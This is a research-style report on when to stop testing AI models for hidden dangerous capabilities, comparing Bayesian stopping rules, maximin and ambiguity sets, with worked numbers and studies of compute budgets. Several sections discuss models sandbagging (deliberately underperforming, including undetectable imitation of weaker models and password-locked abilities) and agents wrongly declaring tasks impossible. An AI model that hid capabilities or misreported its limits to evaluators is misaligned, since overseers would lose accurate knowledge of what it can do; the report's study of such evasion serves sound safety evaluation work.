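# When to stop eliciting AI capabilities if no prior on hidden capability can be justified

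## The stopping decision and why a single prior may fail

Capability elicitation is the effort to get an AI model to perform as well as it can. Developers and outside evaluators do this before a model's release, mainly to learn whether it could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, or break into well-defended computer systems. A plain question in a chat window tests this poorly, because the same model may do far better with a carefully worded prompt, software tools, more computing time per answer, or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Testers also use versions of the model with weaker safety training, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

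Hidden headroom is the difference between what a model has shown in testing and what it could do under better elicitation. No test measures it directly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on capability, because it reflects only what that developer's own prompts, tooling and fine-tuning budget brought out. Someone with more compute or a better set-up may bring out more. An evaluator who has found nothing therefore has to decide whether to keep looking. An elicitation round is one more unit of effort, with a known cost and an uncertain chance of revealing the capability. A stopping rule determines, after each result, whether to run another round or stop.

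Existing guidance on this point is thin. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises matching elicitation effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. This helps an evaluator choose methods but does not settle how many empty results are enough to justify stopping. Practice can fall short even of this advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for its elicitation commitments because the company listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use without any empirical reason to think these methods were comprehensive enough.

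An evaluator who stops too late wastes some money and delays a release, but can see from the bill how much was wasted. If the evaluator stops too early, the developer releases a model with a dangerous capability that nobody has guarded against, and the evaluator may learn of it only when somebody else finds it. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot take them back. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lean towards extra testing, since missing a capability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary assessment. This asymmetry alone cannot determine when to stop, because it would always justify another round of testing.

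### The single-prior rule

The usual way to find a stopping point starts with the evaluator's prior, p, which is the probability before any testing that the model has the capability. Let q be the detection rate, the probability that one elicitation round reveals the capability if the model has it. Assume that q is the same in every round, that rounds are independent if the model has the capability, and that there are no false positives.

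If the model has the capability, k rounds in a row come up empty with probability (1 − q)^k. If it lacks the capability, they come up empty for certain. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that the capability is present after k empty rounds:

odds after k empty rounds = p / (1 − p) × (1 − q)^k

The odds of a hidden capability are the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.25. Each elicitation round that finds nothing multiplies the odds by the same factor below one, so they shrink steadily but never reach zero.

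Write p_k for the probability that matches those odds. Let M be the loss from releasing a model with a missed capability, S the cost of the strong safeguards that a developer would apply after a find, and c the cost of a round. Releasing the model now carries an expected loss of p_k × M. Running one more round, and releasing if it too is empty, carries an expected loss of c + p_k × q × S + p_k × (1 − q) × M. Subtracting one from the other shows that the extra round pays when

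p_k × q × (M − S) > c

The single-prior rule is to continue eliciting while one more round is expected, under one probability distribution, to avert more loss than it costs. Both quantities must be in the same units. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) makes this point about lawyers searching files, where £5 of analyst time per document must be compared with the £200 of litigation that a relevant document might avoid. Comparing a missed weapons capability with a week of engineers' time is harder, though every decision to stop does so implicitly.

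In this model, looking one round ahead is enough to decide when to stop. A find ends the search, and an empty round always lowers p_k, so each round is worth less than the one before. If a round is not worth running alone, no later round is, so running several together is not worthwhile either.

Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the general theorem. A problem is monotone if, once one-round look-ahead favours stopping, it continues to do so whatever the searcher later observes. In a monotone problem with a fixed last round, one-round look-ahead is optimal. Without a fixed last round, the theorem needs a further condition, which is met if the loss is the sum of a bounded part and a running cost that never falls. Elicitation as modelled here meets this condition, because the loss from the final decision is at most M and the total cost of testing only grows.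 In a similar example from the chapter, a proofreader pays for each reading and for each misprint left in the text, and should stop once the expected number of new misprints found in the next reading drops to the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a misprint.

The same inequality appears in search theory. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross (1968) studied the search for an object hidden in one of several boxes, where each look has a cost and may miss the object. He proved that stopping is never optimal while, for at least one box, the detection rate times the probability that the object is there times the reward exceeds the cost of a look. He also showed that a penalty for stopping without finding the object is equivalent to a reward of the same size for finding it, so M − S can be used as the reward in the formula.

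Ross's paper also shows where one-round reasoning fails. In one of his examples there are two boxes, each look costs 50 and the object is worth 100. No plan of one or two looks is worthwhile, but a plan of up to three has a slightly positive expected return, because an empty look in one box raises the probability that the object is in the other. An evaluator with several different methods could be in that position, since the failure of prompting may raise the probability that only fine-tuning will work. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a location that no search can reach, and there the optimal stopping rule may require looking several stages ahead. The one-round rule is safe for a single method with a constant detection rate. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) extends one-step rules to monotone problems where the searcher is still learning which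 distribution the results come from.

### One case in numbers

The following example compares this rule with its alternatives. A round of elicitation costs 1, releasing a model with a missed capability costs 100, and strong safeguards cost 20, so finding the capability saves 80. The detection rate is 0.3. These figures are illustrative, and the results below are original calculations, not published findings.

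The next round is worth p_k × 0.3 × 80, or 24 times p_k. It pays for itself while p_k is above 1/24, about 0.042. Take a prior of 0.05. The first round is worth 1.2 and costs 1, so the evaluator runs it. If it comes up empty the probability falls to 0.036, a second round is worth only 0.85, and the search ends. Higher priors prolong it:

| Prior | Value of the first round | Empty rounds before stopping | Probability remaining at the stop | Expected total loss under the rule | Expected loss from release without testing |
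|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.036 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 | 0.040 | 11.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 9 | 0.039 | 17.7 | 50 |

All three searches end with nearly the same probability that the capability is still there, because the stopping threshold does not depend on the prior. The prior determines how much work it takes to reach that threshold. If the prior is below 1/24, the rule recommends no testing. If it is below 1/80, even a perfect test costing 1 would not be worth running, because full knowledge of the model would save less than 1 on average.

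The choice of prior therefore matters a great deal, and setting it too low can add more to the expected loss than setting it too high. Suppose the evaluator assumes a prior of 0.05 and runs one round, but half of all models like this one have the capability. The expected loss is then 39, about 21 more than the 17.7 for an evaluator with the right prior. If the evaluator instead assumes 0.5 and runs up to nine rounds when the right prior is 0.05, the expected loss is 9.9 rather than 4.8, a difference of about 5. This asymmetry may favor erring high, but deciding how high still requires a prior.

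### Risk and ambiguity

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people can calculate probabilities, as with dice, or estimate them from a record of similar cases, as with fire insurance. Under uncertainty, the situation is so nearly unique that nobody can group it with similar cases and count outcomes. Later writers call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty for which nobody can justify a single probability distribution.

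Daniel Ellsberg tested the distinction in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. In both cases, people favour the bet whose chances they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow".

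Researchers still disagree about whether this pattern is a mistake. Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices obey certain consistency axioms acts as if they held a single prior, and he thought people who choose as Ellsberg described should correct themselves on reflection. Ellsberg thought reasonable people could reflect and decline to. Even if Savage was right, elicitation poses a more practical difficulty. An evaluator can always write down a number, but a board or regulator relying on the result needs some reason to accept 0.05 over 0.5, and in the case above that choice makes the difference between one round of testing and nine.

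The record of earlier models, the obvious basis for a prior, is sparse. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public evidence on 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Most of the closed systems had no compute estimate, and Costa argues that such gaps are not random but result from developers' disclosure habits. The audit covers general capability, and evidence on dangerous capabilities is probably poorer still, because a capability that nobody ever elicits is never recorded, so a count of past misses will be too low.

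Even a good record would describe models other than the one being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated "High" but not "Critical" on the company's scale for cybersecurity. Its successor, Astra, reached Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a significant increase in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. A prior for Astra based on Sol's results would probably have been too low. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gains from elicitation for an incremental improvement, but a larger jump may need much more experimentation. A single number may therefore be defensible for a minor update to a well-studied model.

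The other difficulty is that a test result depends on more than the model. Costa treats a score as the product of the model, the benchmark version, the prompting protocol, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. When the evaluation organisation METR revised its time-horizon tasks, a doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, based on the seven systems measured on both. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim which omits its elicitation set-up is a claim about a testing configuration. It cites METR work in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agentic tasks. In its own audit of academic papers on reasoning models, only 21% of full texts disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. A prior based on how often past models "could" do something would therefore often reflect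 how they were tested. Studies of how scores rise with computing budget can narrow the possibilities, but they do not by themselves yield a probability.

This rules out some easy repairs, though it does not show that forecasting is hopeless, and Costa explicitly says it is not. One repair is to treat ignorance as even odds. With two possibilities, "has the capability" and "lacks it", that gives a prior of 0.5 and nine rounds. If the evaluator instead lists three possibilities for the same model (no capability, partial, full) and worries only about the last, equal shares give a prior of 1/3 and seven rounds, so the stopping point depends on how the evaluator divides the possibilities. Another repair is to average the candidate priors. The mean of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.25, which gives six rounds, but the equal weights are themselves a prior that somebody would have to defend.

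### Assuming the capability is present

So far, stopping has meant releasing the model with ordinary precautions. Under the assume-present option, the evaluator also ends elicitation but applies strong safeguards, as though testing had found the capability. In the numerical case, the loss from this option is 20 whether or not the model has the capability, so an evaluator can calculate it without a prior.

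Developers have done something close to this several times. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that in May 2025 the company applied the ASL-3 standard, a set of defences against sophisticated non-state attackers, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not yet determined whether the model required it. (Anthropic (2023) has since revised the underlying policy repeatedly, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.) OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, from July 2025, reports that the company activated its safeguards for "High" capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

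Astra is the fullest example, though not a pure one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal uses that did not meet the new requirements, but it also kept testing, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The precautions delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and OpenAI warned users that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A developer that assumed the worst about every model would face such delays and disruptions each time, often unnecessarily. However, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls restricting access a rational hedge for a developer that cannot bound what others will elicit.

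Adding this option also undermines the argument for looking only one round ahead. At a prior of 0.5, assuming the capability is present has an expected loss of 20. Running one more round and then making the best available choice has an expected loss of 21, because a single empty round lowers the probability only to 0.41, where safeguards are still better than release. An evaluator looking one round ahead would therefore stop at once, but the full plan of up to nine rounds, with release if all are empty, has an expected loss of 17.7. By the same original calculation, such an evaluator would stop testing at any prior above 0.25, although testing is still better up to about 0.65. An evaluator with this option has to compare whole plans. The answers of one, five and nine rounds still hold because all three priors are below 0.65.

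That comparison still requires a prior. The alternatives start from either an ambiguity set, which contains the states or probability distributions that the decision-maker won't rule out, or a single estimate that the decision-maker admits may be badly wrong. Maximin chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In search theory, *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) similarly replaces the probabilities of the hiding places with an opponent who hides the object to make the search as long as possible. Minimax regret compares each action with the best that someone who knew the truth could have done, and chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Gamma-maximin uses a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and chooses the action whose expected result under its least favourable distribution is best. Info-gap robustness measures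 how large an error in a best estimate an action can tolerate while still meeting a stated requirement. Statistical bounds limit how often a testing procedure would miss a capability that its methods can reveal, but don't establish how probable the capability was before testing. Critics reply that each of these rules implicitly assumes a prior.

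## Deciding which possibilities the rule must cover

Maximin guards against the worst possibility on the evaluator's list, so it offers no protection against a danger left off that list. Minimax regret and gamma-maximin depend on their lists in the same way. Even info-gap robustness requires the evaluator to say how a best estimate could be wrong. The evaluator therefore has to decide which possibilities belong in the ambiguity set before choosing a rule. If the set omits a real danger, the evaluator can follow a cautious rule exactly and still release a model recklessly. But including every conceivable capability may make testing pointless, because no amount of testing would rule them all out.

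### Absent, reachable or unreachable

The single-prior calculation allowed for only two states, absent and present, and used a single detection rate of 0.3 for any capability that exists. But a capability that exists may be reachable, meaning that at least one method available to the evaluator would reveal it in enough rounds, or unreachable, meaning that none of those methods would reveal it in any number of rounds. The three possible states are therefore absent, present and reachable, and present but unreachable.

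Reachability depends on the evaluator's methods as well as on the model, so it can change while the model stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. Researchers on Project Naptime later gave the same model a new scaffold (software that supplies a model with tools and organises its steps). It then exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. *The Elicitation Game* notes that such improvements in elicitation are sometimes discovered long after a model's release.

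Empty rounds cannot tell an evaluator whether a capability is absent or unreachable. Let a, r and u be the prior probabilities that the capability is absent, reachable and unreachable. A run of k empty rounds is certain if the capability is absent, and equally certain if it is unreachable. Only a reachable capability makes the run less likely, by the same factor (1 − q)^k as before. This gives

probability that the capability is present after k empty rounds = (u + r × (1 − q)^k) / (a + u + r × (1 − q)^k)

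As k grows, this falls towards u / (a + u) but stays above it. The odds of unreachable against absent remain u to a, even after a thousand rounds of testing. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) gives the general principle that evidence equally likely under two hidden states does not change the odds between them.

In the numerical case, a prior of 0.2 on hidden capability led to five empty rounds and a remaining probability of 0.040. Suppose that 0.05 of that 0.2 belongs to a capability that testing cannot reach. By this report's calculation, the evaluator now stops after four empty rounds, because further rounds can find only the reachable part. The probability that the capability is present is then 0.097, more than twice as high as before, and more testing could not bring it below 0.059. If the probability of an unreachable capability (u) were more than a quarter of the probability of absence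 (a), no number of empty rounds would give release a lower expected loss than strong safeguards. Whether testing can justify release therefore depends on the ratio of u to a, which the tests cannot estimate.

Reachable and unreachable capabilities are also hard to distinguish in practice. An unreachable capability has a detection rate of zero, but one with a rate of 0.001 per round would go undetected through nine rounds 99% of the time. An evaluator who can run only nine rounds should plan as if both were unreachable.

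A capability can be out of reach because nobody has found the right method to elicit it, or because the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and that knows how the evaluator perceives its answers, can always act as though it drew fewer. A sufficiently thorough test can therefore expose a weaker model posing as a stronger one, but not the reverse. The proof assumes exact imitation and leaves open whether a given model could work out the answers it would need, so it shows that undetectable sandbagging is possible but not that it is likely.

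A capability that the evaluator cannot elicit can still do harm if attackers have methods that the evaluator lacks, if somebody invents a new technique after release, or if the model uses it unprompted. Otherwise it does none. The numerical case assigns the full loss of 100 to every missed capability. An evaluator who wants to assign a smaller loss to a capability they cannot elicit needs an argument about what outsiders could elicit, because the test results don't show this.

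### What more computing effort reveals

Experiments can still narrow the set by showing which kinds of extra effort keep producing results. One kind is the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model may read and write while working on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this closely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

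The study's main experiment tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. The study also used existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In all, the study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

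In the main experiment, each model made ten independent attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt exceeded the model's working memory, the model summarised the earlier turns and continued from the summary. It could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts, the software reported whether each submission was right. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

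The table's fourth column gives the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the usual published budget (or the top of its range) to the largest one tested. The fifth column, calculated for this report, is that gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the largest budget |
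|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some |
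| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 of 6 |
| Capture-the-flag (cybersecurity) | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | Not compared | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (cybersecurity) | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Not compared | 3 of 5 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were large, but they varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. On TerminalBench the gain was only 1.3 points, but the largest budget was less than 1.5 times the usual one. Per tenfold increase in budget, the models were improving almost as fast as on FrontierMath. A small gain may therefore mean only that the testers did not extend the budget very far, not that there is little capability left to find.

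McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has flattened by its slope at the end. If y(B) is the average score reached with a budget of B tokens, and "cap" is the largest budget tested, the slope is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap / 2)) / log10(2)

This is the gain over the last doubling, converted into points per tenfold increase. A curve counts as having reached a plateau if this value is below 1. Since log10(2) is about 0.3, a model must gain at least about 0.3 points over the last doubling to count as still improving. That threshold is low. With five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, two extra successes in 355 attempts would be enough. All ten models met it, which is good evidence that 50 million tokens did not exhaust what they could do, but little evidence of how much remained.

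A plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the testing protocol as well as the model. On the same questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 levelled off without feedback but was still improving when it received automated feedback on whether its answers were right.

HealthBench is a starker case. All six models had levelled off within the usual token budget, so an evaluator looking only at tokens would have stopped there. But allowing repeated submissions raised the success rate by 14 points over the first submission. Splitting the same total budget among ten separate attempts, and counting a success if any attempt met the standard, raised the rate from 50% to 78%.

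The software could also end an attempt early if a model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, more than nine in ten attempts ended this way on every main benchmark except TerminalBench. A curve cannot rise after the attempt is over, so this stopping rule may explain some of the flatness on those benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues describe weak gains as "a property of our protocol", and they used only one scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three scaffolds across five models, likewise argues that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do.

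A plateau can support the conclusion that more tokens, used in the same way by the same model, would probably not reveal the capability. That conclusion does not carry over to another scaffold, or safely to the next model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

Averages are also a problem because an attacker may need only one success. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, distinguish average performance, which takes many samples to measure, from best-case performance, which takes a few expensive attempts in which people help the model past incidental obstacles. They report that one such experiment, in which Claude agents built a compiler, cost about $20,000. Few evaluators will run many experiments at that price, and a handful of failures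 is a poor reason to exclude a capability that succeeds one time in twenty. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success relative to effort, for example per dollar spent, which would at least show how hard the testers had tried.

### When an agent concludes that it cannot

Kang, Gwon and Park tested whether evaluators can use a model's own account of its limits to settle what its scores cannot, in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026). They gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 41 tasks based on publicly known and already patched software flaws. Each run could last up to 2,000 turns, and automatic checks recorded which of 16 increasingly serious results it achieved.

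Left alone, the agents rarely used that allowance. DeepSeek ended 97% of its runs itself, and MiMo 93%, often after declaring the work finished or further progress infeasible. When the software prompted the agents to continue and let them summarise their progress once the record grew too long, the average number of verified results rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo. An evaluator who had accepted the agents' own stopping points would have missed more than a third of the results they could reach with these changes.

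DeepSeek's summaries judged at least one particular result impossible in 83% of its runs, and MiMo's did so in 49%. DeepSeek later achieved 10.6% of the results it had judged impossible, and MiMo 13.7%. In runs without such a judgment, the rates for the same tasks and results were 21.8% and 28.7%. Success was about half as common after a judgment of impossibility, so these judgments are some evidence that a run will fail to achieve the result, but they don't prove that the result is impossible. They also may not have caused the failures, since a run that is already going badly may be more likely to produce one.

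Kang and colleagues also tried restarting stalled agents and having the summaries record such judgments as unproven. On the 21 tasks where a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached the most serious result, these changes raised the average from 5.95 to 6.65 for DeepSeek and from 6.4 to 7.6 for MiMo. With the restarts alone, DeepSeek averaged 6.14, which suggests that the original wording of the summaries was part of the reason for its lower score.

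The same runs are evidence against the constant detection rate used so far. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 verified results between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Repeating one method yields less and less, though changing the method can restart progress. An evaluator who estimates the detection rate from early rounds will therefore overstate what later rounds of the same kind can rule out.

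### Bounding the model or bounding the risk

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on capability. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with further training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with it, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. They also argue that a model that narrowly fails at each component of a dangerous task may pick up the missing skills from information supplied while it works. On their view, a failed search is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent.

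*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, addresses a different question, which is how to set an upper limit on the harm that particular models could do in one particular deployment. This does not require knowing everything the models could ever do. For misuse by people, testers play the part of the likely attackers. If the testers are at least as capable as the attackers and still fail, the attackers will probably fail too. The post's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is larger than the likely combined pool of lone terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

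A comparison of testers' and attackers' resources must cover methods as well as labour, as the running example shows. If the capability is reachable and attackers use the same methods as the testers, both have a 0.3 chance of detecting it in each round. By this report's own calculation, if the testers run nine rounds, the chance that they miss the capability and attackers then find it is at most 4%, however long the attackers try. If the testers run one round and the attackers nine, that chance is 67%. If the capability can be reached only by a method that the attackers have and the testers lack, the testers' rounds do not reduce the chance that attackers find it.

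The two positions are closer than they first appear. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, when the risk is misuse, evaluators need only consider what people can elicit, and that evaluators who are better at elicitation than attackers could in principle assess it. They doubt that current evaluators are better. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, especially if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training and the attackers cannot. Evaluators lose this advantage in access if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. If the attacker is a state with secret expertise, evaluators may not know how skilled they need to be to outperform it.

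Redwood acknowledges that its comparison holds only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed, so testers must repeat the work as methods improve. It also acknowledges that no team can match the whole research community over the life of a model whose weights are public. Testers can adopt a published method as readily as a terrorist can, but this helps only if they rerun the tests.

The sources disagree more sharply about models that withhold capabilities (sandbagging). Barnett and Thiergart think that training a model on a task may expose sandbagging where people can supply good examples, but not where the capability exceeds what people can demonstrate. Redwood considers this an open empirical question and lists what a developer would have to show: that the model would also hold back on the training tasks, that the training signal would penalise it for doing so, and that training would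 remove the behaviour. Redwood also argues that if a model sandbags selectively, underperformance on a few important tasks may stand out against its other results, while underperformance on many tasks gives ordinary training more chances to remove it.

Developers can test such claims on models with planted capabilities. *The Elicitation Game* trains models to hide an ability until they receive a password, then checks which methods recover it. If a method recovers the ability, that is good evidence that it works against that kind of hiding. But Redwood Research points out that planted hiding may work differently from hiding that arises on its own, and that testers can plant only an ability they already know how to observe.

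Redwood's comparison supports excluding some possibilities when the weights are secure, the likely attackers are few or unskilled, and the testers keep their methods up to date. It supports far fewer exclusions if the weights are public or the attacker is a state. Counting people does not help rule out what a model might do by itself.

### Writing down the set

The procedure below is an original proposal, although several of its parts have precedents.

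1. State whose use of the capability matters. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend asking what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, because a model's absolute ceiling is increasingly hard to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. If the model itself is a possible source of harm, list it too.

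2. List the routes by which the capability could emerge. Goemans and colleagues supply three headings: more computing at the time of use, better systems around the model (including fine-tuning and scaffolds), and restricted assets such as classified data or specialised hardware. Deliberate withholding needs its own entry. Mark each route as tried, available but untried, or unavailable. A capability that only unavailable routes would reveal is unreachable.

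3. Keep every possibility in the set unless there is evidence for removing it. Beside each exclusion, record the evidence, the model version, the full test set-up and the budget.

4. Write down what would reopen each exclusion: a new model, a newly published scaffold, a leak of the weights, or a fall in computing prices that puts a larger budget within an attacker's reach.

5. Fix the list before testing begins, so that a disappointing or expensive result cannot quietly shrink it. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, which could hold such a list.

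The evidence needed differs from one exclusion to another:

| Possibility to exclude | Evidence that could justify it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| More computing would reveal the capability | Flat results under several set-ups, well past the budget that the named attackers could afford | A plateau under one set-up, or a result from an older model |
| A better scaffold would reveal it | Testers with more skill and labour than the attackers, access to the same published methods, and a schedule for repeating the tests | The agent's own statement that the task is impossible |
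| Fine-tuning would reveal it | Failed fine-tuning on closely related tasks, or secure weights and no fine-tuning access for outsiders | Failed prompting |
| Restricted assets would reveal it | Good reason to think that none of the named attackers holds such assets | The testers' own lack of them |
| The model is withholding it | Training that penalises underperformance on similar tasks, supported by trials on planted capabilities | A long series of low scores |

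The evaluator will not be able to rule out every possibility by argument. Goemans and colleagues warn that even a standard built around particular actors may not let a developer foresee everything that outsiders could elicit. The evaluator should keep the remaining possibilities in the set and not assign them small probabilities for convenience, since doing so would bring back the unsupported prior that the set was meant to replace.

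No such evidence is available in the numerical case, so all three states stay in the set: the capability is absent, reachable with a detection rate of 0.3, or present but unreachable.

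## Worst-case loss and the choice to assume the capability is present

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin, the rule of choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, in work that includes *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949). According to Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Wald took it up out of concern about how to specify priors, which is the evaluator's difficulty too. If L(d, s) is the loss from plan d when the true state is s, the rule is

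choose the plan d for which the largest L(d, s), over all states s in the ambiguity set, is smallest

When the result depends partly on chance, as when a method has a 0.3 chance of working, L is the average loss in that state. So the evaluator still needs a detection rate, but not a probability that the capability exists.

### Why testing never starts

In the numerical case, assuming the capability is present leads to a loss of 20 in all three states (absent, reachable and unreachable). If the model has the capability and the evaluator begins with a round of testing, the evaluator loses 1 for that round, then either 20 for safeguards, whether or not testing has found anything, or 100 for release. The total loss is at least 21. Releasing the model untested could lead to a loss of 100. The smallest worst-case loss is 20, so the maximin choice is strong safeguards with no elicitation.

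This result, an original calculation like the others in this section, holds for any number of methods and any detection rate, even a perfect one. Suppose a single round of testing adds 1 to the loss and shows for certain whether the capability is present. The evaluator would lose 1 if it were absent and 21 if it were present. Maximin rejects the test because 21 exceeds the loss of 20 from assuming the capability is present without testing, although the test would save 19 whenever the model was harmless. An evaluator with a single prior would run the test at any prior between 1/80 and 0.95.

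Economists know the same pattern from trials of medical treatments and social policies. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) compares a new policy with the status quo and proves a condition under which maximin leads to a "no-data rule", which ignores the trial's results. The condition is that the status quo's worst result over all states equals its worst result over the states in which keeping it is the right choice. Strong safeguards meet this condition if they are treated as the status quo, because they bring a loss of 20 in every state, including those where they are needed. Ordinary release does not meet it, because its worst result over all states is a loss of 100, while it brings no loss in the states where release is the right choice.

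One possible repair is to judge each plan by a quantile of its loss in each state, such as the loss it stays within 95% of the time, instead of by its average loss. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) shows that this can allow the use of trial data, as long as mistakes are rare enough. It does not help the evaluator here, because if the capability is present, every plan that includes a round of testing loses at least 21 however lucky the testers are. Every quantile of that plan's loss is therefore at least 21.

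### If the developer will not assume the worst

Some developers may be willing to apply strong safeguards only after testing has found something. Suppose an evaluator is working with such a developer and has ten methods, each taking one unit of effort to try. If the model has the capability, exactly one method would reveal it, but the evaluator does not know which.

Trying all ten methods loses at most 30, which happens if the last method is the one that works and the developer then pays for safeguards. Stopping earlier risks a much larger loss, because the capability may respond only to an untried method. The worst loss is 100 with no testing and 109 after nine failures. Under maximin, the evaluator should therefore try all ten methods. If the budget doesn't cover all ten, the evaluator should try none, because a partial search adds to the worst-case loss without ruling out the worst outcome.

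Repeating one method with a detection rate of 0.3 gives a less abrupt answer, because each extra round lowers the average loss if the capability is present. If the capability, when present, is certain to be reachable, the evaluator stops after 23 rounds that find nothing, with a worst-case average loss of about 23.4. The single-prior rule, with a prior of 0.5, stopped after nine.

If the capability may be unreachable, an evaluator who tries all ten methods and then releases the model could lose 110, while one who releases it at once could lose 100. Under maximin, the evaluator again runs zero rounds of testing, but now releases the model with ordinary precautions. When the assume-present option was available, the evaluator skipped testing because safeguards gave a better worst case. Here the reason is that nothing can reduce the worst-case loss below 100, and testing only adds to it.

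A similar problem arises if the safeguards might fail. Suppose the ambiguity set includes a state in which attackers get past them completely. In that state, assuming the capability is present loses 120 and releasing the model untested loses 100, so maximin favours release. To reverse that result, the safeguards would have to prevent more than 20 of the 100 even in that state. Such a failure is plausible, since Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) predicts that the company's first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". Anyone relying on maximin therefore needs evidence about the safeguards, even though the rule requires none about the model.

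### A missed prize and a missed danger

Economists who study search have mostly concluded that maximin means no search. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) and *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) both set the rule aside as trivial for that reason and use minimax regret instead. Maximin rules out search because of how such models score a failure to find anything. In Auster and Che's model, a searcher pays to open boxes that may contain a prize. A searcher who stops empty-handed gets zero, whether all the boxes were empty or one held a prize. The worst case is therefore that there is no prize, and then any search wastes money.

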